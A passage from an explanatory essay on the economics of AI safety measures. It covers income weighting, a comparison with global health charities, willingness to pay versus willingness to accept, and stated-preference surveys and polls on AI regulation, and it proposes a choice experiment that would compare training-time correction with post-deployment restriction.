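The correction ranks higher under the unweighted sum, even though it prevents a tenth as many deaths as the restriction. The restriction ranks higher under both of the other methods. Using one value of life for everyone, as Shulman and Thornley do for Americans, has a similar effect to weighting but needs no income data.

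That simpler method can go wrong if poor people have to pay for the measure themselves. Suppose the clinics charge each patient $30 for the restriction. It is worth only $20 to each patient, who has more urgent uses for the money, but an analyst who used the average value of life would value it at $96 and approve it. Weights avoid this mistake if the analyst also applies them to costs. Their main drawback is that choosing γ involves a judgement about fairness. Some economists also prefer to leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

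Weights matter less for measures that prevent extinction, because these protect everyone. They still affect who should bear the cost, and income can change whether a person wants the restriction. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ = 2, anyone consuming more than about 1.6 times the US average would want the AI stopped immediately. Someone consuming half the average would let it run until their consumption had tripled.

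This function can't be used for the whole world because it gives a negative value to the life of anyone consuming less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. That implies billions of people would be better off dead. An analyst who wants to count everyone affected needs a different function or the same value of life for everyone.

### The comparison with global health charities

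Some critics of large AI safety budgets point out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. The $10 million value of a statistical life is 2,000 times as much, so money spent on AI safety at $10 million per life saved could save far more people if it went to those charities.

The comparison mixes up a value with a cost. Ten million dollars is the most a society would pay to save a life, while $5,000 is what a charity spends to save one. We can instead compare the $5,000 with the cost per life saved of Shulman and Thornley's package. If the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives on average, at about $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000.

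The charities still cost less per life saved on both estimates, and their results are far easier to check. The AI measures could match them if, at a cost of $10 billion, they saved 2 million lives on average, which means lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. A donor who values all lives equally should therefore choose AI safety over global health only if a particular programme seems likely to do at least that well, or if preventing extinction has a large value beyond saving people alive today. The charities couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still save a life for every $5,000, so the comparison applies best to the next few million dollars donated.

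The objection is weaker for a government. A US agency that decides how to protect Americans usually can't send its budget to clinics abroad, and it already pays millions of dollars for each life saved on roads or in factories. Voters might still reasonably ask why a life abroad should count for so little.

### Starting from a right to safety

All of these buyers have to pay for safety. If people instead have a right not to bear the risk, the standard becomes willingness to accept, and for large risks this can change the figures enormously. Take the earlier calculation based on Jones's assumptions, in which a person who consumes $56,000 a year pays out of a single year's consumption to remove a risk r. To accept the same risk, the person would demand extra consumption equal to a share a of that year's consumption, which solves

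1 − 1/(1 + a) = 180 × r.

| Risk of death | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $101 | $101 |
| 0.1% | $8,500 | $12,300 |
| 0.5% | $26,500 | $504,000 |
| 0.56% or more | at least $28,000 | no amount is enough |

Suppose a correction removes a 0.1% risk for 400 people, and a restriction removes a 0.5% risk for 100 others. The correction is worth more by willingness to pay ($3.4 million versus $2.7 million), but the restriction is worth more by willingness to accept ($50 million versus $4.9 million). The order reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed, because only willingness to pay is limited by what people own.

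The exact amounts depend on the assumption that the person pays or receives everything in one year. Spreading compensation over a lifetime would make larger risks acceptable, but only up to a limit. Jones finds that, with γ at 3, a person would refuse a 2.6% risk of extinction even in exchange for infinite consumption.

The choice of standard also affects how an analyst values the service that a restriction takes away. If developers may release what they like, users have a claim to the service, and the analyst should ask what compensation they would need to give it up. If the public has a right to safety, users have no claim to a dangerous service, and the analyst should ask what they would pay for it. Recognising the public's right therefore raises the value placed on safety and lowers the value placed on the lost service, both of which favour restriction.

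A strong argument for a right to safety is that the people at risk from AI did not agree to the risk, and many are too poor to pay much to avoid it. But if everyone could demand unlimited compensation, one person's refusal could block a system that would save many lives. Governments usually handle this conflict by allowing small risks and setting firm limits on large ones. For ordinary accidents, an analyst can use either willingness to pay or willingness to accept compensation, because the two nearly agree. For an extinction risk of half a percentage point or more, the ranking of interventions may depend mainly on which right the analyst assumes, a choice that better data on the interventions would not settle.

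## What surveys can reveal about the value of safety measures

After deciding whose willingness to pay to count, an analyst has to find out what those people would pay. Without market prices, economists use stated preferences, which are valuations based on survey answers rather than on what people buy or do. The two main methods are contingent valuation, in which researchers ask about a price directly, and the discrete choice experiment, in which they infer a price from choices between packages.

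### Asking people for a price

In contingent valuation, an interviewer describes an improvement and asks what the respondent would pay for it. Robert Davis first used the method in 1963, to value a wilderness area in Maine for hunters and tourists, and got results close to an estimate based on what visitors spent on travel. The method became prominent in the United States after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. Many people who would never visit the Alaskan coast still cared about it, and market prices didn't reflect their loss.

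Early surveys often asked an open question, such as "How much would you pay?" Later ones tend to describe a vote on a specific tax, because people find it easier to say yes or no to a price than to come up with one. The researcher shows each respondent one amount and varies it between respondents.

Suppose 80% of respondents would vote for an AI safety measure that cost their household $10, 50% if it cost $50, and 20% if it cost $100. A majority would support the measure at any price below about $50. For a cautious estimate of the average, the analyst assumes each household would pay only the highest amount it is known to accept: $100 for 20% of households, $50 for another 30%, $10 for another 30%, and nothing for the rest. The average is $38, so the measure is worth at least $38 million to a million households.

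### Inferring a price from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several features. The researcher then estimates how much each feature adds to a package's appeal, V. For example, the result for two safety measures might be

V = 0.60 × correction + 0.45 × restriction − 0.02 × cost in dollars,

where correction and restriction are 1 if the package includes them and 0 if it doesn't. These coefficients are invented. In the usual model, called a logit, the chance that someone picks package A over package B is

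1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

Willingness to pay for a feature is the extra cost that exactly cancels out its appeal:

willingness to pay = coefficient on the feature / −(coefficient on cost).

Correction is therefore worth $30 (0.60/0.02) and restriction $22.50 (0.45/0.02). At $30, a package with correction is as appealing as a free package with neither measure, so half of respondents would choose it. About 55% would choose it at $20.

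The formula applies only if the measures don't affect each other's value. If they are substitutes, the researcher can add a coefficient for having both. With a coefficient of −0.25, the pair would be worth $40 instead of $52.50.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) used this method to price features of AI assistants. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users. Each user made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in how the provider handled users' data. Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data.

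These prices reflect how respondents weighed each feature against money, but they are probably too high for the average user. Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimation, so people unwilling to buy either plan did not lower the prices. Only a quarter of ChatGPT users in the survey were paying for a personal subscription. The features also concern privacy, which benefits the person who pays, whereas a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone.

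### Choice experiments without a price

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest choice experiment on AI policy. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three features, each with two possible values.

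| Feature | Preferred value | Alternative | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI | 12.5 points |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | 2.9 points |
| Level | International | National | 2.9 points |

The 12.5 points are the difference between a proposal that aims at safety and an otherwise similar one that aims at innovation. The figure doesn't measure what safety rules add compared with having no rules, because nobody tested that comparison.

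The experiment did not include cost as a feature of the policies, so it can rank them but can't put a dollar value on any of them. For example, its results imply that people would choose a safety proposal written by technology firms at national level 53% of the time, and an innovation proposal written by governments at international level 47% of the time. On average, respondents would give up their preferences for government authorship and international level to get the safety objective, but we can't tell whether they would also pay $5 or $500 for it.

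The safety effect was 22.2 points in the UK and 16.8 in the United States, but only 3.0 in India and 1.3 in China, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. It was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. A government that consulted mainly the first group would underestimate how much the wider public favours safety.

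*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Respondents chose between pairs of AI systems for medical diagnosis, loan applications or education, each with four of the principles. Relative to solidarity, the lowest-ranked principle, privacy had the highest coefficient, 0.226, while non-maleficence, which covers safety, had 0.144. Safety therefore added about 64% as much appeal as privacy, but this experiment also left out price, so its results can't be used to estimate how much people would pay for either.

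Even if the experiment had included a price, it couldn't have compared correction with restriction. Its description of non-maleficence combined a system "designed with safety as a priority", which training could provide, with one that "protects against misuse by bad actors", which access limits could provide. Respondents always saw the two together.

An average can also hide large disagreements. Carroll and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups with different preferences. Suppose each group had the same invented cost coefficient of −0.02 per dollar.

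| Group | Share of respondents | Coefficient on safety | Implied willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.02 | $1 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 0.13 | $6.50 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.18 | $9 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 2.08 | $104 |

The average willingness to pay is about $12.50, so a safety feature that cost $10 per person would pass a cost-benefit analysis. But in a referendum, 92% of people would vote against it if they voted according to their survey answers.

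### What polls leave out

Polls usually find overwhelming support for AI safety measures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

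Quinnipiac's question comes closest to including a trade-off with the words "even if it slows down AI development", but it doesn't specify how long the delay would be or what people would lose. Someone who would accept a week's delay and someone who would accept ten years would both answer yes.

The share of people who support a safety measure doesn't show how much they would pay for it. If 90% of people would pay $5 for one measure and 60% would pay $50 for another, the first is more popular, but the second is worth far more, an average of $30 per person compared with $4.50. Polls that make people choose between policies can rank them, but they don't measure willingness to pay either. For example, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its own polling, voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered.

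Support also depends on how the pollster asks. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 80% of US registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg's 16.8 points for the United States look much smaller, partly because they include pairs in which both proposals had the same objective. The figures imply that Americans picked the safety proposal about 65% of the time when the objectives differed. That is still well below 80%, perhaps because respondents also had to consider who would write the rules and at what level.

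Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Restriction deals mainly with the first danger and correction with the second. The answers are weak evidence of what either kind of measure is worth to people, because they may worry most about a danger that is expensive to reduce.

### When the answer ignores the size of the benefit

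The best-known evidence against contingent valuation is a study from the early 1990s. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil, and told different groups that the nets would save different numbers of birds.

| Birds saved per year | Average willingness to pay | Implied price per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
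| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

On average, respondents said they would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Critics of the survey method think respondents were expressing support for the environment, or paying for the satisfaction of doing something good, rather than valuing the birds.

The same behaviour would ruin a comparison of AI safety measures. Suppose people say they would pay $50 for a correction that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and $50 for a restriction that lowers it by 0.1 points. The survey would rank the two as equal, although the correction removes five times as much risk. Converting the answers into a price per percentage point would give $100 for the correction and $500 for the restriction.

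Defenders of contingent valuation reply that the bird study was badly designed. The researchers interviewed people in shopping malls and described the smallest number of birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and the largest as "about 2%". Respondents may reasonably have treated both as small. Several other studies have found that the value of a whole programme is consistent with the values of its parts.

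Some insensitivity is also compatible with sensible preferences. A second measure is worth less if it overlaps with the first, as correction and the cap on an AI's actions did. Respondents who pay less for whichever measure comes second in a survey may be taking this into account. But overlap is a poor explanation for insensitivity to risks of death. Small probabilities are harder to picture than birds, and overlap can't explain why people would pay almost the same for a measure that saves ten times as many lives.

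### Answers that cost nothing

Another problem is hypothetical bias, people's tendency to state a higher value when they won't have to pay. Carroll and colleagues, discussing the limitations of their own study, cite the well-known example of people who say they value privacy but then use services that put it at risk.

If everyone overstates all values by the same proportion, the order by willingness to pay doesn't change, but the order by net benefit can. In the invented choice experiment, correction was worth $30 and restriction $22.50. If they cost $18 and $12 per person, correction has the larger net benefit, $12 against $10.50. But if people gave cost more weight when spending real money, the cost coefficient might be −0.03 instead of −0.02. Correction would then be worth $20 and restriction $15, and restriction would have the larger net benefit, $3 against $2.

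Researchers can reduce the bias by making answers binding. Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants, stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then picked one model at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing the service got access at that cost, and the others did not get access or pay.

Because the bid doesn't affect the price, participants do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a subscription at $6 but bids $3 would miss out on a $2 gain if the price was $4. If they bid $10 and the price was $8, they would pay $2 more than the subscription was worth to them. This method works well for a subscription, but nobody can sell a single participant a lower chance of a global catastrophe.

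### Goods that people have never thought about

People regularly buy food and housing, but few have considered how much they would pay for a change in an AI's training. Survey respondents may make up a preference during the interview, and a different description of the change might have produced a different one. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, only 23% of respondents correctly answered all three simple questions, such as which of four companies develops AI. Those who did preferred safety over innovation about as strongly as the rest, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the preference. But putting a dollar value on a particular safety measure requires much more understanding than preferring safety in general.

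Better explanations have limited benefit, because a survey also has to give respondents an estimate of what a measure would achieve. If that estimate is inaccurate, their answers are less relevant.

In 1993, a panel of economists advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration set out how to make contingent valuation more reliable. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, chaired it. After hearing from 22 experts, the panel recommended that researchers should:

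- interview people in person, not by telephone or in shopping malls;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax for a specific measure;
- describe the threat in detail, including the best and worst cases, and what the measure would do;
- make clear that the payment is for this measure, not for the general cause;
- ask follow-up questions to check that people understood;
- prefer cautious estimates, and so ask about willingness to pay instead of willingness to accept.

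The panel thought that surveys of this quality could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. Such surveys are expensive, though, and many economists still trust only evidence from what people actually buy. If the public has a right to safety, following the last recommendation would also greatly understate the value of avoiding large risks.

The AI choice experiments described here fall well short of these standards because they relied on online panels and described each feature in a few words. Their results may be good enough to show which features people like, but not to decide how much a government should spend.

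### A survey that would price correction against restriction

A brief search of papers published since 2025 found no survey comparing what people would pay for training-time correction with what they would pay for post-deployment restriction, although one may exist. A choice experiment could make this comparison using packages like these.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Training-time correction | Yes or no |
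| Post-deployment restriction | Yes or no |
| Deaths from AI accidents avoided each year | 100, 200 or 400 |
| Harmless requests that the AI refuses or handles badly | None, 1% or 5% |
| Extra tax per household each year | $10, $30, $60 or $120 |

Respondents could also choose neither package, which would mean no measures, no deaths avoided and no tax. Unlike Zou, the researcher should keep those answers in the estimation. The survey should start with ordinary accidents because people can picture a few hundred deaths more easily than a small change in the chance of extinction. A separate version could then cover catastrophes.

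The kind of measure and its results have to vary independently. Otherwise, a high value for correction might only mean that respondents assumed it would save more lives. Suppose the estimated coefficients are 0.30 for every 100 deaths avoided, −0.10 for every 1% of harmless requests that fail, and −0.02 for each dollar of tax. Correction has an additional 0.10 because people prefer it even when the results are the same, and restriction has no such bonus. A correction that avoids 200 deaths with no failed requests is then worth

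(0.10 + 0.60) / 0.02 = $35,

while a restriction that avoids 300 deaths but makes 1% of requests fail is worth

(0.90 − 0.10) / 0.02 = $40.

If the restriction made 2% of requests fail, the two would be equal. The analyst could update these values whenever better evidence on the measures' effects appeared, without rerunning the survey. For packages with both measures, the researcher would have to show their combined results, allowing for any overlap.

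The survey wouldn't need to be very large. Carroll and colleagues estimated most coefficients with a standard error of about 0.02 from 829 people making 11 choices each. At that precision, the $7.50 gap between correction and restriction in the first invented example would have a margin of error of roughly $3, ignoring uncertainty about the cost coefficient.

Insensitivity to scope and hypothetical bias are bigger threats than sampling error, so the survey should test for both. To test for insensitivity to scope, the researcher could show half of the respondents packages that avoid a tenth as many deaths. If this half would pay almost as much per package as the other half, the researcher shouldn't use the survey to price safety.

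To test for hypothetical bias, the researcher could give each respondent in some groups $50 and let each group vote on whether every member should contribute $20 to a real AI safety project, with the majority's decision binding on all. Other groups would hold the same vote with imaginary money. If 70% voted yes with imaginary money but only 40% with real money, respondents probably treated the tax in the main survey as less real than an actual tax. The researcher should then lower the estimated values, though a correction based on $20 contributions might not be right for a national tax.
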